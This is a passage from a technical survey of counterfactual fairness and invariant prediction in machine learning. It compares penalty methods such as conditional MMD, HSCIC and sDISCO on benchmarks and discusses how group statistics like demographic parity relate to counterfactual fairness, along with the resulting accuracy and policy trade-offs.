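To test the models under shift, Veitch and colleagues trained them on reviews in which sentiment matched the label 30 percent of the time, then varied this figure in the test data. Always predicting the label opposite to the sentiment would be right 70 percent of the time in training, but only 20 percent of the time when the figure was 80 percent. Models without a penalty had partly learned this rule, and their accuracy fell steeply as the association reversed. On the causal task, it was worse than chance at 80 percent. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy under shift, but were slightly less accurate on data like the training set.

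They also tested the penalties on MNLI, the language-inference dataset described earlier, with negation as Z. They divided the examples into six groups, one for each of the three labels with and without negation, and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. The conditional penalty greatly improved this worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair of sentences the same label, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

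### When invariance is the best worst-case choice

Another predictor may do better in a new domain than the best invariant one. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error across compatible domains. They prove that this is the best invariant predictor if the earlier conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of Z occurs with at least two different labels. A model that does better by using Z under one association loses that gain under the opposite association.

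The result fails when T, the part of the text tied to both Z and Y, carries information of its own, as the phrase "I laughed throughout" did. In an extreme causal case, T copies Z and Y copies T, so an invariant predictor must ignore text that reveals the label perfectly in every domain. Even where the result holds, the invariant predictor is a cautious choice, and a company that expects the association to stay the same would do better with a predictor that uses it.

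### Penalties for other kinds of attribute

A low penalty does not guarantee invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a prediction would change with Z. If a predictor outputs "yes" for 70 percent of cases under either value of Z, changing Z might alter anywhere from none to 60 percent of its predictions.

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) prove a sufficient condition in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*. A prediction is invariant, in the distributional sense, if it is independent of both Z and the other inputs given a valid adjustment set S, and if the record determines the exogenous variables of those inputs. They acknowledge that this last assumption is strong and untestable. Their penalty, HSCIC, uses the same kernel distance to compare, for each value of S, the joint distribution of the prediction, Z and the other inputs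 with the distribution they would have if the prediction were independent of the rest. Unlike the 2021 penalties, it handles continuous or high-dimensional attributes.

The sufficient condition is strict, because a fixed function of its inputs can be independent of the inputs outside S only if it ignores them. When Quinzan and colleagues predicted income in the Adult dataset, with gender and age as the protected attributes, S consisted of race and nationality. A model with a penalty of exactly zero would therefore predict income from race and nationality alone. Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 predictor also uses only non-descendants of the protected attributes, and the two methods had similar accuracy once the estimated effect of gender and age was near zero.

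In practice, Quinzan and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable loss of accuracy, such as 5 percent, and using the largest penalty weight that keeps the loss within that limit. But the final version of their paper, *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (2024), states that the penalized quantity implies invariance only when it is exactly zero. It also reports that convincing real examples that meet the assumptions are hard to find.

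The evidence for intermediate penalties comes from simulations with known counterfactuals, where Quinzan and colleagues measured how much each prediction varied as the attribute changed. In one simulation, raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 1 cut this variance from 0.056 to 0.0014. In another, the same increase cut it by only 11 percent, while the squared error rose from almost nothing to 0.0035. On data simulated from the 2021 causal and anti-causal graphs, HSCIC performed about as well as the original penalties.

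HSCIC is also slow. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduces CIRCE, a kernel penalty that takes less computation, and reports that HSCIC needs three times as many regressions and has to repeat two of them for every small batch of training data.

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) replaces the kernel comparison with distance correlation. Among cases with similar labels, it measures whether pairs that differ more in the nuisance attribute also tend to differ more in their predictions. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 only if the prediction and the attribute are independent given the label. Computing it directly for a batch of n cases takes memory proportional to n³, but the paper's sDISCO version gives the same result with memory proportional to n².

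They trained models on biased data and compared the penalties on test sets without that bias, except on MNLI, where they again measured accuracy on the worst group. The FairFace task is to predict a person's sex from a photograph, with skin tone as the nuisance attribute. The Waterbirds task is to tell water birds from land birds, with the background as the nuisance attribute.

| Method | FairFace | Waterbirds | MNLI, worst group |
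|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 74.4% | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| Conditional MMD | 82.4% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| HSCIC | 74.8% | 85.3% | 71.6% |
| CIRCE | 82.2% | 89.4% | 51.6% |
| sDISCO | 85.0% | 87.4% | 76.0% |
| Group DRO | 84.0% | 86.5% | 75.5% |

Conditional MMD gained only one point on MNLI, the dataset on which Veitch and colleagues had reported a large improvement. Kavak and colleagues used a smaller language model, and either that or the tuning could explain the difference. Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest error, came within about a point of sDISCO on all three datasets, but it works only with discrete groups. On images of simple shapes with continuous labels and nuisance attributes, predictors trained with sDISCO explained 69 percent of the variance in the label, compared with 57 percent for HSCIC and 42 percent without a penalty.

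Kavak and colleagues also generated true counterfactual images by moving a shape while keeping its size. An ordinary model's size predictions changed considerably, while those of a model trained with sDISCO on both coordinates hardly changed. When the penalty covered only the horizontal position, the model became less sensitive to both coordinates, but some sensitivity remained.

### Shifts between data sources

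Tan and colleagues study shifts in which Z is the source of a record. A model can learn to recognize a hospital by an acronym its staff use, then guess the label from how common each label was at that hospital. The acronym still identifies the hospital later, but the guess goes wrong if those frequencies have changed.

Their toolkit simulates this by resampling. In training, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the main test this ratio was reversed. The three datasets contained clinical notes that might mention drug abuse, hospital records for predicting death, and posts that might contain hate speech. These are the accuracies on the worst group:

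| Method | Drug abuse | Death | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Discarding cases to balance the data | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

This is weaker evidence against the 2021 method than it appears. Tan and colleagues derive conditional independence as the goal, but their MMD penalty compares the sources without conditioning on the label, so it encourages marginal independence instead. They also included one method that accounts for the label, which trains the model to prevent a second network from identifying the source. It averaged 0.56, no better than ordinary training.

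Discarding cases until label and source are independent removes the benefit of learning the shortcut. In anti-causal data, it also removes the conflict between the two conditions, because a prediction that is independent of the source given the label is then also independent of the source overall. But balancing requires enough cases for every combination of label and source, which is difficult when there are many rare categories, and a continuous attribute has no categories to balance. Penalties such as HSCIC and sDISCO are more clearly useful in these settings.

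Accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy after the shift poorly. However, worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the sources' rates, so Tan and colleagues suggest simulating several shifts before deployment and fitting a line to the results to predict performance. Their simulations kept the overall share of positive labels fixed, as their robustness result requires. Their example of the hospital that seeks out notes about drug abuse violates that condition. If that hospital stops seeking them out and the other hospital continues as before, such notes become rarer overall.

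## Whether a group statistic can stand in for counterfactual fairness

An auditor can calculate each group's acceptance rate from ordinary records, but no record contains counterfactual outcomes. It would therefore be convenient if a group measure could determine whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that demographic parity can. In the 2024 note on counterfactual fairness, written as a reply, Silva concludes that neither standard implies the other, "not even approximately".

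### From counterfactual fairness to parity

One half of the argument in Rosenblatt and Witter is sound under a single assumption, that the exogenous variables U are independent of A. For any two groups a and a′,

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a′) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

The first equality averages the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group a. The second uses the assumption: once A is set to a′ for everyone, predictions depend only on U, which has the same distribution in both groups. The last holds because the people it describes are already in group a′. Equality between the first and last expressions in the chain is demographic parity.

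Silva accepts this result for the graph A → X ← U → Ŷ, which is the test-score model with a predictor that uses U. The collider X blocks the only path from A to Ŷ. But the implication no longer holds after small changes to the graph.

- U may be associated with A. In an earlier version of the test-score model, U averaged −2 in group 1 because its members tended to come from poorer families. A predictor that reports U is counterfactually fair there, but it gives group 1 lower scores.
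- The predictor may use a variable that A does not affect but that is associated with A. The lender who decides by zip code is an example. If 60 percent of group 0 but only 20 percent of group 1 live in the accepted zip codes, the acceptance rates differ by 40 percentage points.

Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple link to parity either. If the modeler permits the path through the test score, the university with the 70-point cutoff passes even though it admits 50 percent of one group and 2 percent of the other.

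Rosenblatt and Witter defend their assumption on moral grounds. They take U to represent what is within a person's control, and argue that without the assumption, a person's "worthiness" would depend on race or sex. This is a reason to want such a U, but it does not make the real background causes of a test score independent of race.

The predictor must also be able to recover the part of U it uses. Kusner and colleagues proved in 2017 that parity follows if A and X together determine that part of U, and if any observed inputs are independent of A given that part. In the earlier coin example, the coin could be recovered from the record in only one group, so the condition failed, and the reported scores violated both parity and counterfactual fairness.

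### The step that Silva rejects

The other half of the argument runs from parity to fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define a latent variable as its output:

U = Ŷ′(X, A)

Their new predictor outputs U. Demographic parity makes U independent of A, and changing A while holding U fixed cannot change the predictor's output. They conclude that a "trivial modification" makes every predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair.

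Silva rejects the definition of U. A latent variable in a causal model stands for something that helped produce X, but U here is a number calculated from X. Treating such a number as a real cause is an error that Silva calls reification.

Suppose a company hires the best 30 percent of group 0 and a random 30 percent of group 1. The hiring rates match, so parity holds. The proof then uses the decision itself as the applicant's background trait. If the best applicant in group 1 is not drawn, the proof implies that the company would also have rejected this person as a member of group 0, when in fact it would have hired them.

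Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness for a specified causal model. They explain that their theorem covers a designer who has only the predictor and may build a causal model to go with it. The theorem is true in that setting, but it doesn't protect applicants, because the designer can pick a model under which the predictor counts as fair. Silva instead holds the model fixed. The corrected test score is then a counterexample, because it always satisfies parity but is counterfactually fair only if ρ, the correlation between a person's scores in the two worlds, is 1.

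The experiments that accompany the theorem also count against it. On the law-school data, Rosenblatt and Witter compared their version of the Level 2 predictor, which infers each student's knowledge, with a simpler way of reaching parity. The simpler method finds a student's percentile within their own group and assigns the grade at that percentile in the whole population. Both satisfied parity as far as their test could detect, yet they ranked students of the same race and sex very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter ask how two algorithms can be fair under the same definitions and still disagree so much about individuals. They can because parity restricts only the distribution of predictions within each group, so shuffling the predictions among a group's members would preserve it.

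They propose that a fair predictor should rank the members of each group in the same order as an ordinary predictor does. Silva reran part of the experiment and found that the ordinary predictor's ranking was only weakly related to the students' actual grades, which leaves little reason to preserve it.

### A different statistic for each graph

Even where a group statistic can stand in for counterfactual fairness, demographic parity may be the wrong one. Veitch and colleagues showed that an invariant prediction is independent of the attribute either overall or given the label, depending on how the data arose. Anthis and Veitch later added calibration and made the stronger claim that, in the right causal graph, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies the matching group measure.

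They assume that A shares no cause with X or Y and that the association between A and Y is purely spurious. They also assume faithfulness, which requires every independence in the data to follow from the graph, with none arising because effects happen to offset each other exactly. As before, W is the part of the input that A does not affect. Their three cases are:

- **Measurement error, paired with demographic parity.** Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one, and the label is the record. The path is W → crime → Y ← A. Y is a collider, so W is independent of A.
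- **Selection on the label, paired with equalized odds.** A dataset contains only people who had laboratory tests, and both illness (Y) and social class (A) affect who gets tested. Selection opens a path between W and A that runs through Y, and conditioning on Y closes it.
- **Selection on predictors, paired with calibration.** A bank has records only of its customers, and both finances (W) and A affect who becomes a customer. Selection opens the path Y ← W → S ← A, where S is membership in the dataset. Conditioning on W closes it, so people with the same W are equally likely to repay, whatever their group.

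To test the pairings, Anthis and Veitch started from the Adult income data and added an invented attribute, A, that split people into two equal groups. They gave A an effect on the inputs by changing the recorded race to "Other" for 80 percent of the people with A = 1. They then introduced each kind of bias in turn and trained a counterfactually fair predictor, which averages an ordinary predictor's outputs for A = 0 and A = 1. These are the gaps between the groups:

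| Group measure | Data with measurement error | Data selected on the label | Data selected on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

The matching gaps, on the diagonal, are all below half a percentage point, and every other gap is at least 7.9 points. An auditor who picked the wrong statistic would have judged a fair predictor unfair. But the experiment tests only one direction of the claim, because Anthis and Veitch built a fair predictor and measured its gaps but did not check whether a predictor trained to have no gap would be fair.

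The pairing with calibration is also weaker than the other two. If W is independent of A, so is every function of W, and the same holds given Y. But calibration compares people who have the same prediction, and they may still differ in W. Suppose A has no effect on income, and 60 percent of medium-income customers and 90 percent of high-income customers repay their loans. A predictor that approves both kinds of customer is counterfactually fair. If medium-income customers make up half of those approved in group 0 and 80 percent in group 1, and the rest have high incomes, then 75 percent of approved customers repay in group 0 and 66 percent in group 1. The predictor therefore fails the yes-or-no form of calibration that Anthis and Veitch use. It would pass if it gave the two income levels separate scores, so the pairing requires a predictor that keeps all the information in W about Y.

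### How little an independence guarantees

Fawkes and Evans reach a much more pessimistic conclusion with the smallest possible example. Z and Y are both 0 or 1, Z may affect Y, and there are no other variables. Y plays the part of the prediction. Every case then belongs to one of four types, according to how Y would respond to Z. Suppose the records show that Y is independent of Z and that P(Y = 0) = 0.5. Each column below describes a population that would produce exactly those records:

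| Type of case | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is always 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Y is always 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Y equals Z | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Y is the opposite of Z | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| **Unchanged by Z** | **100%** | **50%** | **0%** |

The only restriction is that cases in which Y equals Z must be as common as cases in which Y is the opposite of Z, so that their effects on the rates cancel out. Z can leave any share of cases unchanged, from 0 to 100 percent.

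If the university required 70 points from group 0 and 60 from group 1, it would produce the same pattern and admit half of each group. The table's three populations correspond to ρ = 1, ρ = 0 and ρ = −1, so demographic parity can hold under a policy where every decision depends on the applicant's group.

Even in models with more variables, no set of independence conditions bounds the degree of invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove this by embedding the example in larger models and generating all the other variables independently, which satisfies every independence condition an auditor could impose. They also prove that, among discrete models that satisfy the independences invariance requires, those in which the outcome is invariant have measure zero. This fits their earlier result that in almost all discrete models only functions of variables that Z does not affect are invariant, with rare exceptions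 such as the even-or-odd predictor.

### Cancellation by accident and by design

Anthis and Veitch say that an independence can establish counterfactual fairness, but Fawkes and Evans disagree. The difference is due to the assumption of faithfulness. In populations 2 and 3 above, Z affects Y but is independent of it, which faithfulness rules out. An analyst who assumes faithfulness would therefore infer from the independence that Z has no effect on Y, which leaves only population 1.

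The usual defense of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. If the strength of each effect were drawn at random from a continuous range, the effects would almost never cancel exactly. Fawkes and Evans note that their own theorem has a similar form but supports the opposite advice. The defense relies on independence being vanishingly rare among all models in which Z might affect Y, whereas their theorem shows that invariance is vanishingly rare among the models that already have that independence.

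The defense is reasonable for a predictor designed without the group measure in mind, but much less so for one trained to satisfy it, because training then favors settings that remove the gap, and offsetting effects can remove it. Silva gives a simple case in which X = A + ε and a developer wants a linear predictor that uses X and is independent of A. The result is X − A or a multiple of it. A raises the prediction through X and lowers it by the same amount directly, so the predictor violates faithfulness by construction.

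This predictor is counterfactually fair because, under the equation, A shifts everyone's X equally. If each person instead had a different noise term under each value of A, the same formula would cancel A's effect only on average, but the data would look the same. A violation of faithfulness therefore does not by itself show that a predictor is unfair. The even-or-odd predictor is invariant even though it violates faithfulness, but the university's two-cutoff rule, which also violates it, is invariant only when ρ = 1.

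The main practical proposal in Anthis and Veitch is to find the group measure that matches the causal graph and enforce it with existing tools. This has a serious problem, because enforcing the measure undermines the assumption needed to infer counterfactual fairness from it. Using the measure only to test a predictor trained for accuracy is safer. Even then, an audit in practice can show only that a gap is small, not that it is zero, and a small gap could come from effects that nearly offset each other, which are not vanishingly rare.

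### Tests on edited photographs

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure both kinds of fairness in the same classifiers. They used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from two public collections, CelebA and LFW, and asked human annotators to reject bad edits. This left 230 edited photographs from CelebA, in which the classifiers had to recognize blond hair, and 144 from LFW, in which they had to recognize a smile.

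The table shows the share of predictions that flipped when the photograph changed, and the equalized-odds gap. The gap is the largest percentage-point difference between the sexes among people with the same label.

| Training | CelebA flips | CelebA gap | LFW flips | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 47.10 | 18.06% | 7.66 |
| Penalty on flips | 2.53% | 51.01 | 9.20% | 8.74 |
| Penalty on group differences | 4.61% | 19.00 | 16.07% | 2.15 |
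| Distillation | 4.44% | 13.23 | 7.94% | 1.88 |

Penalizing flips made the classifiers much less sensitive to the edits but slightly widened the gaps. Jung and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to features such as hair length, which differ between the sexes in these photographs but were meant to stay the same in the edits. A classifier that can no longer rely on a beard or a jawline may rely on hair length instead. On CelebA, editing hair length flipped 15 percent of predictions for the ordinary classifier and 20 percent for the one trained to avoid flips. Jung and colleagues also prove that a counterfactually fair classifier's gap cannot exceed its greatest sensitivity to such a feature.

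Their remedy is the distillation method in the table. It averages an ordinary classifier's outputs for the two versions of a photograph, then trains a new classifier to output that average for both. This reduced the reliance on hair length and improved both measures.

These results do not contradict Anthis and Veitch, whose graphs exclude any common cause of A and the input. The results also depend on the choice of which features change with a person's sex. If the edits had also changed hair length, the predictions of a classifier that relied on it would have flipped more often, and the classifier would have looked less counterfactually fair.

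The penalty on group differences tests whether reducing a group gap also reduces individual flips. On LFW it removed almost three quarters of the gap, but flips fell only from 18.06 to 16.07 percent, a change about as large as the variation between training runs. On CelebA the same penalty cut flips by more than half. Jung and colleagues infer that faithfulness fails in these datasets, but the results don't establish this, because faithfulness concerns exact independence and the remaining gaps were not zero. The LFW result does show that a developer can close most of a group gap and leave most of the individual flips in place.

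### What failing and passing a group test show

Failing a statistical test can show that decisions are not counterfactually fair, but only under causal assumptions that link the statistic to counterfactual fairness. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, in a model of the Berkeley admissions without confounding, counterfactually fair decisions must satisfy demographic parity. Under that model, the gap of about 9 percentage points between men's and women's admission rates means that the decisions violated the basic standard of counterfactual fairness, but not that any department favored men.

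The failure may instead mean that the causal model is wrong. Rosenblatt and Witter built a version of the Level 3 law-school predictor, which is based on residuals, and compared its predictions across four groups defined by race and sex. If the groups had the same distribution, differences as large as those they found would arise by chance about six times in a quadrillion. They describe the predictor as "ostensibly" satisfying counterfactual fairness but violating parity. Silva objects that such a statement means nothing if the causal model is wrong. The test is strong evidence against the Level 3 model, because that model requires the residuals to be independent of race and sex. The predictor is therefore no longer guaranteed to be counterfactually fair.

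Passing a test of equal acceptance rates establishes less than failing it. If nothing confounds A and the prediction, equal rates show that intervening on A would not change the overall acceptance rate, but it could still change individual decisions. The rates do limit how many decisions could depend on A. If a university accepts 5 percent of each group, at most 10 percent of its decisions could change with the applicant's group, because each change must involve an acceptance in either the actual or the counterfactual case. But those 10 percent could include every applicant it accepted. To rule that out, an auditor needs evidence beyond the group statistics, such as knowledge that the predictor uses only inputs that A does not affect.

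## What counterfactual fairness costs in accuracy and in outcomes

A counterfactually fair predictor usually has to ignore some of the information in a person's record, which tends to make it less accurate. In the law-school study, its error was 5 or 6 percent higher. But if the recorded labels are biased, a predictor that matches them less closely could be closer to the truth. Universities and banks use predictions to make decisions, and people may care more about who graduates or repays a loan than about the error of a forecast.

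### The least error that fairness adds

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculate the smallest loss of accuracy that any counterfactually fair predictor must accept. They assume that U is independent of A and that A and X together determine U. With two groups, fairness adds at least this much to the average squared error:

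Var(A) × E[(m₁(U) − m₀(U))²]

Here m₁(U) and m₀(U) are the average labels of people with the same U in group 1 and group 0. A fair predictor must give these people the same prediction, and the best one is the average of m₁(U) and m₀(U), weighted by group size. For cross-entropy, the added error is the mutual information between A and Y given U, which measures how much information A adds about the label once U is known.

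In the red-car example, the two averages are equal, so fairness adds nothing to the squared error. If discrimination instead lowered the final mark of every student in group 1 by 10 points, and the groups were equally large, Var(A) would be 1/4 and fairness would add 25 to the squared error, because the compromise would be 5 points off for everyone. If group 1 made up only a tenth of the students, fairness would add 9. The predictions would be 1 point too low for group 0 but 9 points too high for group 1, so most of the added squared error would come from the smaller group.

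Zhou and colleagues also show how to turn an ordinary predictor f into a fair one. For a person with inputs x and counterfactual inputs x′, the fair prediction is

Ŷ = P(A = a) f(x, a) + P(A = a′) f(x′, a′)

The average of f's two predictions for a person, one in each world, is the same in both worlds, like the average of the person's two test scores. It is therefore fair for any predictor f. If f is the most accurate predictor possible, this average is the most accurate fair predictor.

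Under Zhou and colleagues' assumptions, this average equals the mean of Y given U, so a predictor trained on U alone could be just as accurate. In their simulations, however, averaging was more accurate than predicting from U, even with exact counterfactuals. Since both methods have the same optimum under the theorem, the advantage must come from how well each learns from limited data.

A designer can also accept some unfairness to gain accuracy. Generali Lince and colleagues, who redraw chance disturbances in the counterfactual world, prove that the best compromise is a weighted average of the ordinary and fair predictions. Keeping a share α of the original unfairness reduces the added squared error to (1 − √α)² of its full amount, so keeping a quarter of the unfairness removes three quarters of the added error. In one of their simulations, where the inputs predicted the outcome almost perfectly,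 the fully fair predictor's root mean squared error was about 100 times the ordinary one's.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) divides the loss of accuracy among causal paths and concludes that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Under its definition of a fully fair predictor, A must have no direct or indirect effect on the prediction, which can reduce accuracy more than removing the total effect. Suppose Y = X − 4A plus noise, where X is the score from the test-score model and the groups are equally large. A lowers X by 10 points, so it lowers Y by 14. A counterfactually fair predictor can subtract A's effect and keep 5U, which adds 14²/4 = 49 to the squared error. But this predictor offsets a negative indirect effect with a positive direct one. A linear predictor with neither effect must give everyone the same prediction, which adds another 25.

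### When the counterfactuals are wrong

The averaging method needs each person's counterfactual inputs, which a designer can only estimate. Suppose f changes by at most L for each unit of change in its inputs, and the estimates are never wrong by more than ε. Zhou and colleagues prove that changing A then moves the averaged prediction by at most Lε, and they give a similar bound for the loss of accuracy. For example, if f changes by at most half a point per point of test score and the estimated scores are within 4 points of the truth, changing A moves the prediction by at most 2 points.

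These bounds help only if ε is small, and no one can verify that from the records. The test-score model and its reversed version fit the same records, and both satisfy the theorem's assumptions. For someone in group 1, the two models' counterfactual scores differ by 10 points if the person scored 65 and by 30 points if the person scored 75.

When Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the counterfactuals in their simulations, fairness fell more than accuracy, though averaging still did better than the other fair methods. Another problem is that f learns from real records but must then score estimated ones, which may look quite different. Zhou and colleagues therefore add each person's estimated counterfactual to the training data, with the person's actual label. On simulated law-school data with gender as the protected attribute, this was fairer and more accurate than two earlier methods.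 *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* reports another test with noisy counterfactuals, in which several fair methods, including averaging, were about equally robust. Random noise does not test the effect of errors in the causal model's equations.

### Accuracy on unbiased labels

All these costs assume that the recorded labels are the right target. Anthis and Veitch ask how a fair predictor trained on biased data would do in a population without the bias. Under the assumptions they used to match group measures to causal graphs, they prove that the most accurate fair predictor in the biased data is then the most accurate predictor of any kind in the unbiased population, in either of two cases:

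- Selection into the data depends on A and the label, and each label is equally common in both populations.
- Selection into the data depends on A and the predictors.

In the unbiased population, only W, the part of the input that A does not affect, helps predict Y. The fair predictor relies on W, so it remains the best predictor if the average of Y given W is the same in both populations. Selection on predictors does not change this average. Selection on the label does not change it either if the labels are equally common, by the Bayes' rule argument used for the film reviews.

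Anthis and Veitch use a predictor that averages f(X, 0) and f(X, 1), weighted by group size. It leaves X unchanged, so it doesn't need counterfactual inputs. Its predictions are fair if the association is purely spurious, but may not be otherwise. If f is the corrected test score, (X − 70 + 10A)/5, and the groups are equally large, our applicant with 65 points gets the average of −1 and 1, which is 0. With the 75 points they would have scored in group 0, they would get the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. The method of Zhou and colleagues gives the applicant 1 in both worlds.

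In the experiment with the Adult income data, Anthis and Veitch measured accuracy on the biased data and on the original target data:

| Bias in the training data | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, target | Fair, target | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
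| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

The fair predictor gained most under measurement error, which the theorem does not cover. It beat the ordinary predictor by 1.7 percentage points on the target data but was 4.7 points behind a predictor trained on that data. Fairness stops a predictor from treating the groups differently, but it does not restore missing labels. Suppose that 60 percent of people with a certain W succeed, but half of the successes in one of two equal groups go unrecorded. A fair predictor then learns a success rate of 45 percent for everyone with that W and predicts failure, even though most of them succeed.

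With selection on the label, the gain was about 1 point, enough to match the predictor trained on the target data. There was no gain with selection on predictors, because A carries no information about Y among people with the same W, so using A would not have improved the ordinary predictor.

*ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar reversal for other fairness methods, using school-performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels lost accuracy on those labels as they became fairer, but gained accuracy on the unbiased ones.

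Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, aim for a more ambitious target, a fictitious world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. In that world the groups have equal base rates, so demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision do not conflict, and fairness does not reduce accuracy. They adjust real data to resemble this world before training, and report that this works on simulated data and American mortgage records. To justify equal base rates, they assume that the differences in real base rates come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

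Accuracy means something different when a model predicts outcomes in a fictitious world. A crime that the police failed to record still happened, so a predictor can be right about it. But a borrower who would have repaid in a world without discrimination may default in this one. The bank would then lose money on the loan, even though a prediction of repayment would be accurate in the fictitious world.

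### Fair policies and better alternatives

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, evaluate decisions by their results. In their main example, a college has places for a fixed share of applicants and knows only each applicant's race and test score. The value of admitting someone is

P(graduates if admitted | race, score) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0)

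where the target group is historically underrepresented and λ, which is never negative, expresses how much an evaluator cares about diversity. Evaluators can disagree about λ, but they must agree on who is worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a policy admits a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one from the same group, swapping them produces more expected graduates without changing diversity. Every evaluator prefers the swap, so a policy that cannot be improved must use a cutoff in each group.
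2. Because places are limited, choosing one group's cutoff fixes the other's. With two groups, only one number is left to choose.
3. Counterfactual fairness requires applicants with every possible record to have the same chance of admission in both worlds. Cutoffs can achieve this only if the counterfactual scores happen to line up with them, and a small change in the distribution of scores would break the match.

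Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that, for almost every distribution, a counterfactually fair policy is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that the college could choose another policy that every evaluator prefers. They prove the same for path-specific fairness and for two criteria about the effects of decisions.

A second theorem shows that if any score in one group could correspond to any score in the other, a counterfactually fair college must admit everyone with the same probability. Fairness requires each person's chance of admission to equal the average chance over their possible counterfactual records. For the record with the highest chance, that average can equal the maximum only if every counterfactual record has the maximum too, so everyone in the other group must have that chance. The same argument in the other direction covers the first group. The test-score model gave the same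 result when ρ was strictly between −1 and 1.

One simulation had 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the target group, and enough places for half of all applicants. Race affected educational opportunities, which in turn affected preparation and test scores. The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery, but other policies produced more graduates and also admitted more students from the target group.

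For example, suppose a college has 500 places and 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and group 1 is the target group. Half of each group score high. High scorers graduate 80 percent of the time and low scorers 40 percent.

| Policy | Admitted from group 1 | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 250 | 300 |
| Admit all high scorers | 250 | 400 |
| Give ten of group 0's places to low scorers in group 1 | 260 | 396 |

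The last policy beats the lottery on both counts.

The general theorem requires the values of admitting a person in the actual and counterfactual worlds to have a joint density. This excludes models in which the actual score exactly determines the counterfactual one. In the original test-score model, for example, cutoffs of 70 and 60 points are counterfactually fair and can also be efficient. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the exception for a constant shift in scores but expect such exact relationships to be rare. Zhou and colleagues assume an exact relationship to prove that averaging is optimal. A college may therefore have to accept this assumption to rank its applicants fairly instead of using the lottery.

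### Predictions, decisions and the burden of failure

Silva, who was not replying to Nilforoshan and colleagues, argues that counterfactual fairness limits the information a prediction can use and was never meant to produce good policies by itself. Other goals are left to the decision-maker. A university could predict first-year grades fairly and then reserve some places for students from poorer backgrounds. It can make predictions for each applicant separately, but it has to consider applicants together when making offers because each offer leaves fewer places for others. In Silva's view, anyone who expects the criterion alone to guarantee Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it". Silva concedes that the abstract of the 2017 paper used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably.

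The distinction between predictions and decisions answers the objection that a fair predictor ignores diversity, because the university can add that goal later. But the proof also applies to predictions, so the university could have nothing to rank applicants by and still have to admit them by lottery. If it goes back to using test scores, its decisions will no longer be counterfactually fair.

Silva also questions whether outcomes under present conditions should decide who gets a chance. An admissions officer may turn away disadvantaged applicants to spare them a likely failure, and a bank may refuse a loan to a business owner whose community is prejudiced against them. Silva notes that this reasoning assumes the applicant will bear most of the consequences of failing. Besides the government or charity funding mentioned earlier, tax incentives could encourage banks to lend, and a university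 could make it easy for students to transfer to a more suitable course.

Suppose a successful business would earn its owner $10,000, a default would cost the owner $20,000, and the chance of success is 60 percent. The owner should expect to lose $2,000 by borrowing. If a public fund covers half the cost of a default, the owner can expect to gain $2,000, while the fund expects to pay $4,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much society values giving the owner a fair chance. Sharing the cost of defaults can justify more loans, but it does not create more university places, so the lottery would still waste some places.

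The two sides therefore disagree about whether fairness should constrain the final decision and whether a policy should take existing disadvantages as given. They also disagree about what counts as a benefit. In the theorem, a decision's value depends only on the decision and the applicant's record. Someone who also objects to decisions that change with race, whatever their results, may prefer a policy that counts as dominated under the theorem.

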